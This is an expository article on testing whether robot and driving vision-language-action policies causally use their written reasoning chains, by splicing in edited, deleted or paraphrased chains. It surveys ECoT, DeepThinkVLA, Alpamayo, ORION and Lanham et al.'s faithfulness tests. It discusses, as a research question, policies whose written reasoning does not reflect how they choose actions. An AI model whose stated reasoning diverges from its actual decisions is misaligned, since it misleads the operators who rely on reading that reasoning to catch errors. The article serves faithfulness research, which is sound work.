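# Testing whether a robot's written reasoning drives its actions by cutting, editing and rewording it

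## Robot policies that write before they act

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a model that uses camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to control the motion of a robot or vehicle. In robotics, a "policy" is anything that turns observations into actions. Engineers usually make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Given a picture of a table and the words "put the carrot on the plate", a standard VLA outputs only motor commands.

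Some newer VLAs write a short text before they output any motor commands. The text might restate the task, list the steps, and give the positions of the objects in view. Researchers call the practice embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step "chain of thought" that language models write before they answer a question. Each text that a policy writes in this way is a reasoning chain.

Reasoning chains may help a robot succeed more often. People can also read them, so if a chain mentions the wrong object, an operator might catch the error before the gripper closes on it. But the chain is only useful as a check if the motor commands depend on it. A policy could instead have learned to produce sensible text and sensible motion without either influencing the other. The direct test is to change the text while keeping the images and the instruction the same. If the motion changes, the policy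 shows causal reliance on its chain.

### What a reasoning chain contains

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced the practice of having a robot policy write out its reasoning before it acts in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They reported that "think step by step" prompting, which helps language models, does much less for a standard vision-language-action model (VLA), because VLAs learn from relatively simple examples. They also argued that reasoning about subtasks is not enough, because a robot's reasoning must connect to what the camera shows and where the arm is. So they trained a policy, ECoT, to write about both. On the project page, they explain that writing the task, plan and subtask is meant to make the model think carefully, while writing the movement, gripper position and object boxes is meant to make it look carefully.

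Each labelled part of a chain is called a field. The table shows a chain in this format for "place the watermelon on the towel", one of the team's test tasks. The wording and pixel coordinates are illustrative.

| Field | Example text |
|---|---|
| Task | Place the watermelon on the towel. |
| Plan | 1. Move to the watermelon. 2. Grasp it. 3. Move to the towel. 4. Release it. |
| Subtask | Move to the watermelon, because the gripper is still empty. |
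| Movement | Move left and down. |
| Gripper position | [142, 88] |
| Object boxes | watermelon [60, 120, 104, 158]; towel [150, 130, 220, 190] |
| Action (output after the chain) | Seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, one for opening or closing it |

Zawalski and colleagues generated such chains automatically. They ran existing AI models over Bridge V2, a dataset of robot demonstrations, to extract the relevant features, and assembled these into training text. A model trained on this data may not rely on its text when choosing actions. The text and the action for a given moment both come from the same recording, so the model may learn to predict each of them from the image. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that supervised training on annotated demonstrations cannot guarantee that the text influences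 which action the model selects, however good the annotations are.

Zawalski and colleagues built ECoT on OpenVLA, then the strongest open-source VLA, and tested it on 14 real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions and spatial relations, running over 300 trials per policy. They reported that the reasoning chains raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points with no additional robot data. That figure is now dated. On LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, Yin and colleagues list OpenVLA at 76.5% average success and their own policy at 97.0%.

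A higher success rate also does not show that the written reasoning influences the robot's actions. Learning to write about object positions may improve what the network extracts from the image, which would help even if the text had no effect at run time. ECoT provides more suggestive evidence of influence, because it solved some tasks it had previously failed once a person corrected its reasoning in plain language.

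### The policy as two factors

The problem is easier to state with a little notation. Let V be the camera images, L the language instruction, R the reasoning chain and A the actions. Yin and colleagues write a policy that reasons first as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(R \mid V, L)\; P(A \mid V, L, R)$$

The factor P(R | V, L) is the probability that the policy writes a particular chain, given the images and the instruction, and P(A | V, L, R) is the probability that it produces a particular motion, given those inputs and that chain.

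Suppose the carrot is to the left of the gripper, the policy's written reasoning reads "move left", and the arm moves left. The text may have steered the arm, or the image may have produced the text and the motion separately. We cannot tell which happened by watching the policy run normally, because the text and the motion both vary with the image in either case.

An edit test can show whether a policy's actions depend on its written reasoning, R. The experimenter keeps V and L fixed, replaces R with some other text R′, and compares P(A | V, L, R) with P(A | V, L, R′). This replacement, called a splice, bypasses P(R | V, L) because the experimenter supplies the reasoning. If the distribution over actions stays the same whatever text is inserted, the policy does not causally rely on the reasoning. If the distribution shifts, the policy relies on the text to some extent, though possibly on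 something other than its meaning.

Yin and colleagues argue that P(A | V, L, R) should be much simpler to learn than a direct mapping from V and L to actions, because a vague instruction permits many motions and a written step narrows them down. This is plausible for vague instructions. But the network still receives V and L, and the formula doesn't make it rely on the written step more than the picture. When the picture is enough to predict the demonstrated motion, the network may well learn to rely on the picture instead.

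### Queries, action chunks and loops

Each call to the policy, or query, produces one reasoning chain and one action chunk, the short sequence of motor commands that follows from the chain. In DeepThinkVLA's setup for LIBERO, a chunk covers 10 timesteps with 7 values each, so each chunk contains 70 numbers. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the longest tasks run for 450 to 650 steps. If the robot carries out every 10-step chunk in full, one episode of these tasks takes 45 to 65 queries, each with a new image and a new chain.

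This repetition allows two different ways to measure the effect of an edit. In an open-loop test, the experimenter runs the policy on a recorded or pinned observation, once with the original chain and once with the edited chain, and compares the two predicted chunks. The edit doesn't affect later camera images, so the test measures P(A | V, L, R) fairly directly, one query at a time.

In a closed-loop test, the robot executes the actions that follow from the edited chain, and the next image shows the result. Small effects can then add up. For example, an arm that drifts one centimetre too far at each of five queries ends up five centimetres off. Effects can also disappear, because the policy can use the next image to correct the arm's position. So an unchanged success rate after an edit does not prove that the motion stayed the same, and a difference in motion measured in an open-loop test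 may be too small to affect the task. Published studies report both kinds of result, which are easy to confuse when two experiments seem to disagree.

### How the text reaches the motors

How a policy connects its text to its actions determines whether editing the text can change the robot's motion, and by what path. Four designs illustrate the range of these connections.

ECoT generates its reasoning and action as a single autoregressive sequence, one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. A token is a fragment of a word or, in ECoT, a code for part of an action. The action comes last, so the model computes it from a context that includes the entire chain of reasoning.

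DeepThinkVLA generates its text in the same way, but it generates its actions differently. Once the chain is complete, the program appends one empty slot for each number in the action chunk, and the model fills all the slots in a single pass. The value in each slot can depend on the images, the instruction, the chain and all the other slots. Yin and colleagues use training ablations to justify generating text and actions differently.

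Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, has a separate decoder for motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a policy that first writes a "Chain of Causation", a text that links a driving decision to its causes. A trajectory decoder then produces the vehicle's path by refining random noise in several steps into acceleration and curvature values. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the decoder attends to the language model's key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate representations of its inputs and of the text it wrote.

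The driving policy in *ORION* (2025) uses a language model that reasons about compressed scene features and the user's instruction, then generates a planning token. A separate planner produces the trajectory conditioned on that token, so editing the text can change the path only by changing the token.

All four designs allow the written reasoning to affect the actions, but none enforces this dependence, because the image can also influence the actions without passing through the text. ECoT and DeepThinkVLA compute their actions with the image in context. *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that Alpamayo's decoder attends to visual features as well as text representations. In ORION, the scene features enter the same language model that produces the planning token.

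Training does not necessarily make a policy's actions follow from its written reasoning. In the setup that *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes for Alpamayo, the language model learns to reproduce a reference reasoning chain, and the trajectory decoder separately learns to reproduce a recorded path. Neither objective measures whether the path follows from the chain. *Alpamayo-R1* adds a reinforcement learning stage, partly to make reasoning and action more consistent. DeepThinkVLA's reinforcement learning rewards task success and, to a small extent, correct formatting, but not the meaning of the chain. Experiments are needed to determine how much any of these policies uses its text.

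### The tests on text models

Researchers had the same doubt about language models before they had it about robots. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. They considered several ways it might not be. The model might settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterward. The benefit of writing out the reasoning might come from the extra computation that additional tokens allow, whatever the tokens are. Or the model might encode useful information in its choice of words, in a way human readers would miss.

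They designed four tests around these possibilities and ran them mainly on one 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice tasks and sampling 100 reasoning chains per question. The chains averaged four sentences. The model is now several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest, but robotics researchers have adopted the test designs.

In a test called early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut off each chain of reasoning at successive points, starting with an empty chain and adding one sentence at a time. They asked for an answer at each point and compared it with the answer after the full chain. If the answers already match early on, the remaining sentences had little effect on the answer. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions and one set of elementary science questions, but more than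 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

How strongly the answers depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service examination, the chain raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, yet LogiQA ranked second of the eight tasks in how strongly the answers depended on it. A small gain in a robot's task success therefore doesn't show that the text has no effect on its actions.

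In the added-mistakes test, a second language model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence in the chain, the original model continued from there, and the researchers compared the final answer with the original one. In one example, the correct chain multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. With 20% in place of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose a different, wrong option. The ranking of the tasks was nearly the same as for early answering. Because the model rewrites everything after the mistake, the test measures the combined effect of the error and the model's response to it, including any correction.

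To test whether extra computation helps by itself, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots and compared accuracy at different lengths, from no dots up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and on some it fell slightly as the filler got longer. The researchers suggested that such strings may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Edit tests in general could have the same problem, since an edit can disturb a model by making the text unfamiliar as well as by removing information.

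The paraphrase test changes the words of the reasoning but keeps its meaning. A second model, which did not see the question, reworded the beginning of the chain of thought, and the original model continued from there and answered. The rewording was limited to the beginning because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and a paraphrase of them would reveal it. Accuracy with reworded chains closely matched accuracy with the originals, which is evidence against the phrasing containing hidden information.

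Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, which was how often a model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the chain mattered less for easier sums. A likely explanation is that a model needs the chain less when it can work out the answer directly from the question.

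They acknowledged that, without independent access to the model's real reasoning process, each test could provide evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness but could not prove the chain faithful. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) later adapted three of the tests to score individual answers instead of whole datasets, and found that fine-tuning lowered faithfulness on average across four datasets. Other researchers have since disputed whether such scores measure faithfulness at all.

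### From answers to motions

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which either changes or doesn't, a trajectory is continuous, so two trajectories will usually differ by some amount even when the difference means nothing. A decoder like Alpamayo's starts from random noise, so the same reasoning chain can lead to different paths unless the experimenter fixes the noise. The experimenter therefore has to decide how large a change must be to count, and what to compare it with.

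The policy also produces an output dozens of times in an episode. An experimenter can edit the chain at one query or at all of them, and either way the policy then gets a new image and a chance to recover. A language model in the early-answering test answers only once, from a truncated chain.

The hardest problem may be that the image and the instruction already determine the robot's next movement. On the easier set of grade-school science questions, the text model was right 96% of the time both with and without its chain, and cutting the chain short rarely changed the answer. Similarly, when a carrot is directly below a robot's open gripper, the chain "move down" may be accurate and easy to understand, but deleting it might change nothing. The edit tests have to measure how much the chain still affects the motion when the image stays the same.

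## Which edits should change the trajectory

Before editing a reasoning chain, an experimenter needs to predict what the edit should do. Some edits should change the arm's movement immediately, others should matter only later in the episode, and some should make no difference even if the policy relies heavily on its text. Without a prediction, an unchanged trajectory is hard to interpret, because the policy might not use its text or the edit might be irrelevant to the current movement.

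Suppose a table has a carrot to the left of the gripper and a potato the same distance to the right, with a plate behind them and a bowl in front. The instruction is "put a vegetable on the plate", so either vegetable will do. A policy with ECoT's fields might restate the task as "put the carrot on the plate" and plan to move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the plate and release it. Its current subtask would then be "move to the carrot" and its movement phrase "move left". Finally, it would give the gripper's position in the image as [142, 88] and boxes centred on [62, 88] for the carrot and [222, 88] for the potato. The numbers are illustrative, and left in the image is also the robot's left.

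### Two routes from the image to the arm

The causal graph for this policy has four nodes: the image, the instruction, the chain and the action. The image and the instruction each have one arrow to the chain and another to the action, and the chain has an arrow to the action. The image can therefore affect the action both directly and through the chain.

A splice cuts the arrows into the chain but leaves the arrows that go directly to the action. If the action changes, and a self-splice control has ruled out the possibility that splicing itself disturbed it, the change must have come through the arrow from the chain to the action.

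An edit can show that the text can redirect the arm, but the size of the change in trajectory doesn't measure how much of the original motion came from the text. Suppose the arm moves left with the original chain and right when the experimenter replaces "carrot" with "potato" throughout. The image alone might still have been enough to send the arm left with the original chain.

An unedited run also leaves it unclear whether the written reasoning drives the action. When Zawalski and colleagues asked ECoT to pick up a screwdriver, it labelled a hammer as the screwdriver in its reasoning chain and reached for the hammer. The label may have directed the arm, or a single mistake in processing the image may have produced both the label and the reach. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledged that a policy could write one plan and carry out another. They found that chains often correlated strongly with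 actions, but this would also happen if the image drove both.

### When an edit should have no effect

Suppose a table holds a carrot and a potato, and the instruction is "put a vegetable on the plate". Neither the image nor the instruction determines which vegetable to move, so changing "carrot" to "potato" in the chain should redirect the arm of a policy that uses its text. The same edit might not change the arm's path if the carrot is the only vegetable on the table, or if the instruction is "put the carrot on the plate". The policy can then find the target without its chain, so an unchanged path would not show that it never uses its text.

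Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, expressed this kind of redundancy as a limit on information. They considered instructions, not reasoning chains. In the notation introduced earlier, the limit is

$$I(L; A \mid V) \le H(L \mid V)$$

Here H(L | V) is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the image is known, and I(L; A | V) is how much knowing the action then reduces that uncertainty. If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, both quantities are zero, and a policy can fit the data just as well from the image alone.

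The same inequality holds for a chain R given the image V and the instruction L, so I(R; A | V, L) cannot exceed H(R | V, L). In ECoT's training data, this limit is above zero. Zawalski and colleagues derived each movement phrase from the robot's recorded motion over the next four timesteps, then gave these phrases to the language model that wrote the plans. If one demonstrator reached for the carrot and another for the potato, given the same image and instruction, the two chains would differ. The text would therefore help the model predict the recorded action when the image and instruction don't determine it.

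Lian and colleagues argue that when the limit reaches zero, a model cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already provides. This is slightly too strong, because a model might learn to use two redundant cues together. Xie and Alanwar tested this by swapping the instructions given to robot policies in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). One policy architecture completed the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, and on 0% in scenes where the layout identified the task. When they trained a single policy on both kinds of scene, the figures were 98% and 0%. But π0.5, a policy from a different family, carried out the swapped instruction on 28% of the same episodes and completed neither task on 42%. Redundant text is therefore likely to have little effect, but how little depends on the policy's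 training.

### Where the LIBERO tasks leave room for text

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in many of the edit tests, shows how often a robot can identify its task from the scene alone. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, not how much they use language. Researchers usually test VLAs on four of its suites, of ten tasks each. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) later used the task specifications to determine what a robot can learn only from the instruction in each suite. The table combines that analysis with success rates from Lian and colleagues, who trained one policy with instructions and another on images alone.

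| Suite | Scenes | What the ten tasks require | What language supplies | Success on images alone | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | Ten different goals with the same objects in the same places | The goal itself | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Always a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Always one object in a basket | Which object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
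| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Ten goals, most with two or more parts | Little, because eight of the nine scenes host only one task | 86.0% | 92.0% |

A policy without instructions can pick the right bowl in LIBERO-Spatial nine times out of ten because each task in that suite starts from its own arrangement of objects, which the policy can learn to recognise. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own scene. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite where language alone determines what the robot should do.

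Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a much smaller policy of 48.9 million parameters. When they removed its language input, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while the other suites lost at most 11.2 percentage points. They explain the collapse with a sum over possible goals g. Leaving out the robot's joint state, it is

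$$P(A \mid V) = \sum_{g} P(A \mid V, g)\; P(g \mid V)$$

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten goals are about equally likely from the image alone, so the policy in effect picks one at random and succeeds about one time in ten. On RoboTwin 2.0, where the task is clear from the scene, removing the language input raised the success rate by about 2.7 points.

An edit that changes which object a chain mentions should therefore do the most damage in LIBERO-Goal, and Trinh and colleagues found that it did. But the instruction in that suite already states the goal, and the chain mostly repeats it. A policy with a wrong chain can still find the right goal from the correct instruction, unlike a policy told only to move "a vegetable". To isolate the chain's effect, Trinh and colleagues also gave the policy a wrong instruction and a correct chain, so that only the chain identified the original goal.

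The structure of the suites helps us predict the effect of editing goals and target objects, but it is less useful for movement phrases and positions. Editing a phrase such as "move left" could change the arm's path in any of the four suites, even where the robot recovers and completes the task.

### What each field should do

The table below gives predictions for the carrot and the potato. Each row assumes that the policy takes the relevant information only from the field in that row. A real policy may compensate for a missing or wrong field by using the image or the other fields, which should weaken the effect. "Now" means in the action chunk that follows the edit.

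| Field | Deletion | Wrong value | Filler in its place | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later plan step: "move to the plate" | No change now. After the grasp, the destination is uncertain. | "Move to the bowl": no change now. After the grasp, the arm heads for the bowl. | As for deletion | "Go to the plate": no change |
| Current subtask: "move to the carrot" | The arm may go to either vegetable now. | "Move to the potato": the arm turns right now. | As for deletion | "Approach the carrot": no change |
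| Movement phrase: "move left" | The direction is uncertain now. | "Move right": the arm starts to the right now, and may correct itself at the next query. | As for deletion | "Go left": no change |
| Gripper position: [142, 88] | The reach is less accurate now. | [22, 88]: the arm moves right now, away from the carrot. | As for deletion | "x = 142, y = 88": no change |
| Carrot box: centred on [62, 88] | The reach is less accurate now. | Centred on [222, 88]: the arm turns right now. Shifted by one pixel: no visible change. | As for deletion | Same boxes listed in another order: no change |

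A simple calculation gives the directions for the last two rows. Suppose the policy subtracts the gripper's horizontal position from that of the centre of the carrot's box. The original values give 62 − 142 = −80, so the arm should move left. Putting the carrot's box where the potato is gives 222 − 142 = +80, and changing the gripper position to 22 gives 62 − 22 = +40, so either edit should send the arm right. A real network may not compute its motion this way, but any policy that uses these fields correctly should move in the same directions.

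Shifting the box by one pixel changes the distance from 80 to 79 or 81, a change of about 1%. ECoT inherits OpenVLA's rounding of each action value to one of 256 levels, so the shift may not alter the output at all. The boxes in ECoT's training data came from an automatic object detector, and many were probably off by more than a pixel. A policy that changed course after a one-pixel shift would be oversensitive to its text.

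Timing matters most for edits to the plan. To save computation, Zawalski and colleagues have ECoT rewrite its high-level text only every five steps. If the experimenter changes "plate" to "bowl" once, the policy will probably replace the edited plan before the robot grasps the carrot. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the edit at every query until the robot reaches that part of the plan. Otherwise, the path could stay the same because the edit disappeared too early.

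Some fields are harder to paraphrase than others. ECoT's movement phrases come from a list of 729 templates, so a paraphrase like "head leftward" may have the right meaning but never have appeared in training. The training chains also include short explanations, such as a sentence about where the object is relative to the robot. An experimenter could reword the explanation and keep the template phrase.

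ECoT always writes every field in the same order, so deleting a subtask or replacing it with a row of dots may disturb the arm just because the text is unfamiliar. If deletion, filler and paraphrase all change the motion by about the same amount, the loss of meaning is probably not the cause. Wrong values are more informative because, if the reasoning drives the action, they should change the motion in a specific direction. A general disturbance might make the arm wobble or stop, but it would be unlikely to send the arm repeatedly to the potato named in the edit.

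### Regenerating the later fields or keeping them

In ECoT's chain, the movement phrase, the gripper position and the boxes come after the subtask. An experimenter who edits the subtask can either let the policy regenerate these later fields or keep the original ones.

Let r′ be the edited field, R₁ the text before it and R₂ the text after it. If the policy regenerates the later fields, the probability of an action is

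$$\sum_{R_2} P(R_2 \mid V, L, R_1, r')\; P(A \mid V, L, R_1, r', R_2)$$

If the experimenter keeps the later fields, only the second factor remains, with R₂ set to the original text. The first procedure measures the total effect of the field, including its effect on the text that follows. The second measures whether the action depends on the field when the other text is unchanged.

Suppose the experimenter changes the subtask to "move to the potato" and lets the policy continue. The policy may then write "move right" and move the arm right. If the experimenter changes the subtask but keeps the original "move left", the arm may still go left. Both results would occur if the policy derives its movement phrase from the subtask and its action from the movement phrase. In that case, the subtask affects the arm only through the movement phrase.

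Each procedure can also produce misleading results. If the policy regenerates the fields after the edited subtask, it may still write "move left" because the restated task and the plan still contain the word "carrot". The arm then goes left even if the action depends entirely on the text, so researchers should record the regenerated text as well as the motion. If the later fields are kept, the chain contradicts itself in a way that training chains rarely would, and the arm's response may partly reflect that contradiction.

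Results also depend on the order of the fields. ECoT writes its boxes last, so only the action comes after an edited box and the two procedures are identical. In a faster variant, Zawalski and colleagues moved the boxes to just after the plan, where an edited box could also change the subtask and the movement phrase.

A third option is to rewrite the whole chain so that every field agrees. Zawalski and colleagues did something close to this on tasks where ECoT succeeded only 32% of the time. A person could interrupt each episode once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the chain to fit the remark, and the policy used the new chain for five steps. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points. This is good evidence that a corrected chain can change what the robot does, but it doesn't show which field made the difference.

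### Functional and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can have one property without the other. For example, if the arm goes to the wrong vegetable because the written reasoning lists the wrong one, the reasoning has hurt performance but may still be faithful.

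Foutter and colleagues first looked for a link between reasoning and actions in Alpamayo, the driving model, by comparing versions from before and after its reinforcement learning stage. An annotator judged both versions' reasoning chains on 200 driving samples, and the researchers separately measured how far each predicted path was from the recorded one. Sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the later version's chain. But it also fell when both chains matched the scene equally poorly, and when the annotator preferred the earlier chain. The researchers call the link inconclusive. They didn't edit any chains, so this comparison cannot show whether the paths depended on the text.

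Their formal definition of faithfulness does involve an edit. Let o be the observation, and let the chain consist of steps z₁ to z_K. A policy is "mechanistically faithful" if, for any step k and any replacement z′_k,

$$p(a \mid do(z_k = z'_k),\, o,\, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\right]$$

The "do" means that someone has set the step by hand. The right side averages over the later steps, which the policy regenerates from the replacement. The observation o does not appear there because the scene may influence the action only through the chain, so the causal graph has no direct arrow from the image to the action. In the paper's driving example, overwriting the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the road ahead made staying in the lane the obvious choice.

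Mechanistic faithfulness is difficult to train for directly, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They run five pairwise checks, including whether the scene description fits the image, whether the decision fits the justification, and whether the path fits the decision. Their proposition states that, given a perfect judge of consistency, every mechanistically faithful policy passes all five. A policy that passes is not necessarily faithful, because it could write a consistent chain of reasoning while computing its action in another way.

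The first half of the proposition needs an extra assumption. A policy could turn left whenever its final step is "turn right", whatever the camera shows. Its action would depend on the scene only through the chain, so it would satisfy the equation, but its path would contradict its text. The proof sketch rules this out by assuming that each step follows from the meaning of the one before. An edit test therefore has to check which way the trajectory changes, as well as whether it changes.

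Foutter and colleagues then trained Pinocchio, a model that scores consistency, and used its scores as a reward for a driving policy. On about 20,000 held-out scenarios, 61.4% of the policy's outputs passed all five checks, according to an AI judge, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths and correct formatting. That second policy's average path error was slightly lower, however. They also painted hazards such as fallen cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Their policy responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo, a difference of about two scenes. Changing the image tests both routes of the causal graph together, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the path depended on the text.

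The strict definition also excludes policies that most people would want. ECoT's chain gives positions as flat pixel coordinates, with no depth, so the policy must get some of the information it needs for a grasp from the image. ECoT therefore fails the definition, even if changing the subtask reliably sends the arm to the potato. Foutter and colleagues' own planner has the same problem. Its last written step is a pair of labels from a fixed list, such as "turn right", and it must then produce 24 waypoints that fit the bend in the road. Foutter and colleagues call their definition the strongest form of faithfulness, and they adopt it partly because it lets them check each link in the chain separately.

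For a robot arm, it makes more sense to test the choice of target and the fine movement separately. An experimenter could edit the subtask in the written reasoning from the carrot to the potato and see whether the arm changes course. The experimenter could then keep the edited text, move the potato two centimetres, and see whether the gripper adjusts. A policy that passed both tests would be using its written reasoning to choose the target and the image to reach it.

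## Putting an edited chain into a running policy

A policy normally writes its chain and computes its motion in one run, so an experimenter has to interrupt that run to change the text. A mistake here can change the arm's motion when the edit itself had no effect, or hide a real effect of the edit.

### The splice, step by step

Take the table with the carrot on the left and the potato on the right. To test whether the target in the chain steers the arm, an experimenter could do the following at one query:

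1. Give the policy the image and the instruction, and let it write its chain.
2. Stop the program before it computes the actions, or discard them.
3. Change "carrot" to "potato", along with the fields that depend on it.
4. Convert the edited text back into tokens, with the markers that open and close a chain in their usual places.
5. Run the model over the new tokens, so that it replaces the internal representations it stored for the old ones.
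6. Compute the action chunk from the new representations, starting from the same random noise as in the unedited run.

Step 5 is easy to overlook. Each token's entries in the key-value cache depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word also changes the entries for the words that follow. Alpamayo's trajectory decoder receives the text only through this cache. If the experimenter edited the text but left the old cache in place, the path would stay the same and the policy would wrongly appear to ignore its reasoning.

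With ε for the random noise and f for the policy's computation of its motion, the splice measures

$$\Delta(R') = f(V, L, R', \varepsilon) - f(V, L, R, \varepsilon)$$

Only the chain differs between the two terms. The work this takes depends on how the policy connects its text to its actions.

| Policy | Where the edited text goes | What the program recomputes | Source of randomness in the action |
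|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | Before the action tokens, in the same sequence | The edited text and everything after it | None, if the policy always picks the likeliest token |
| DeepThinkVLA | Before the empty action slots | The edited text and all the slots | None in the usual setup |
| Alpamayo | Between the markers around the chain | The cache entries for the chain | The noise that the decoder refines into a path |
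| ORION | In place of three written answers | The final planning round | The planner's random draws |

*VLADriveBench* builds splices for the two driving designs. For Alpamayo, it feeds the replacement tokens through the model one at a time, as if the model had just written them. In exact arithmetic, a single pass over all the tokens should give the same cache, but rounding could differ slightly.

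At each driving step, ORION answers three questions, describing the scene, listing the important objects and choosing an action. In a fourth round, it plans the path from the images and all three answers. The researchers replace the three answers just before the fourth round. ORION therefore cannot revise its chosen action in response to an edited scene description, and the test measures only how the planning round responds to the supplied text.

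### Splicing the original chain back in

The self-splice control repeats the procedure without an edit. The experimenter decodes the policy's chain into text, converts it back into tokens and inserts it like any other replacement. Since the replacement R′ equals the original chain R, the difference Δ should be zero, and any nonzero value is an effect of the splicing.

*VLADriveBench* found that Alpamayo's original and self-spliced caches were identical to the last bit in seven runs of version 1.5 and four of the earlier R1 version. The predicted trajectories were also identical, across 12 runs of v1.5 and 10 of R1. For ORION, the inputs to the action decoder matched exactly, but the trajectories differed by less than 0.002 m at 3 seconds, which the paper attributes to rounding on the graphics processor. The main text reports a difference of exactly zero for all three models, which slightly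 overstates the match for ORION. Still, this difference is small compared with the effects of the edits tested, most of which moved ORION's path by an average of about 0.1 m or more.

These are open-loop results. When Alpamayo v1.5 drove in closed loop with its own chain spliced back in, after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 0.6 m less than the matched baseline (95% confidence interval −1.2 m to zero). The splice was exact, so this drift presumably came from elsewhere in the simulation. A closed-loop experiment therefore needs its own self-splice runs, which also show how much difference to expect without an edit when judging the size of an edit's effect.

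A policy can pass this control even if the splice is broken, because the trajectory will also stay the same if the program never inserts the replacement text. The experimenter should also confirm that an edited chain changes the cache or the inputs to the action decoder.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that driving policies produced nearly identical trajectories when incompatible reasoning was inserted for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, as long as they had either the camera images or the vehicle's recent motion. Removing both inputs can help check the splice, because if the inserted text then changes the trajectory, it must be reaching the decoder.

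Splicing the policy's own chain back in as a control also does not show that an edit's effect comes from its meaning. The policy's own chain is familiar text, so the control does not test how the policy reacts to unfamiliar wording.

### Doubled markers in DeepThinkVLA

Trinh and colleagues had a problem with the markers in step 4. In their unedited runs, DeepThinkVLA wrote a chain and computed its actions in a single call. To insert a chain, they used two calls. The first produced the text, and they discarded its actions. The second computed the actions from a fresh input containing the image, the instruction and the chosen chain.

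The text saved from the first call still included the markers that open and close a chain. The program then added its own pair, so the policy received two opening and two closing markers. At one LIBERO-Goal query checked afterward, converting the text back into tokens otherwise reproduced the original chain exactly. Removing the saved markers before the second call would have avoided the duplication.

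They checked the effect of the two-call procedure at one point, the first query of a LIBERO-Object task. Splicing the policy's own chain back in changed the numbers in the first action by up to 0.024. That is about a quarter of 0.092, the largest of the three components that move the gripper in the original action. The change is unlikely to be random variation, because four runs of the same 200 episodes, on two different processors and two host machines, gave the same result in every episode.

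We can't use this check to estimate how much the procedure changes task success. It covers only the first of the ten actions in a chunk, and an episode in the main experiment can take up to 300 steps, or 30 queries. The shift might be larger at other queries, or point in another direction. When the arm is far from any object, the policy can use the next image to correct a small deviation, but near a drawer handle the same deviation could make the gripper miss. The main experiment also used LIBERO-Goal, a different suite from the one used in the check.

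Splicing the policy's own chain back in over whole episodes would settle the question. If S stands for the success rate in each condition, the cost of an edit then separates into two parts:

$$S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{edited}} = (S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{self-splice}}) + (S_{\text{self-splice}} - S_{\text{edited}})$$

The first part is the effect of splicing, and the second is the effect of changing the text. Trinh and colleagues measured only the sum of the two, which was 20.8 percentage points when they swapped object names in the chain. They say the self-splice runs are a missing control that would take few resources. The doubled markers cannot explain the direction of the main result, because a correct chain moved the robot back toward a goal that only the chain named, and extra markers contain no information about that goal. The markers could still have made the effect look larger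 or smaller.

Comparing two spliced conditions with each other is safer than comparing one with a normal run, because both spliced conditions contain the doubled markers. The markers might still interact differently with different texts.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also spliced chains into DeepThinkVLA. They compared edited chains with gibberish and with no chain, but did not list a self-splice among their conditions. Gibberish and deletion help test whether the meaning of an edit matters, but both change the text, so neither can isolate the effect of splicing itself.

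### Editing once or at every query

DeepThinkVLA rewrites its chain at every query, so a single edit directly affects only one ten-step chunk and suits questions about the immediate response. Editing the chain at every query continues the intervention for the whole episode, which makes it suitable for questions about task success.

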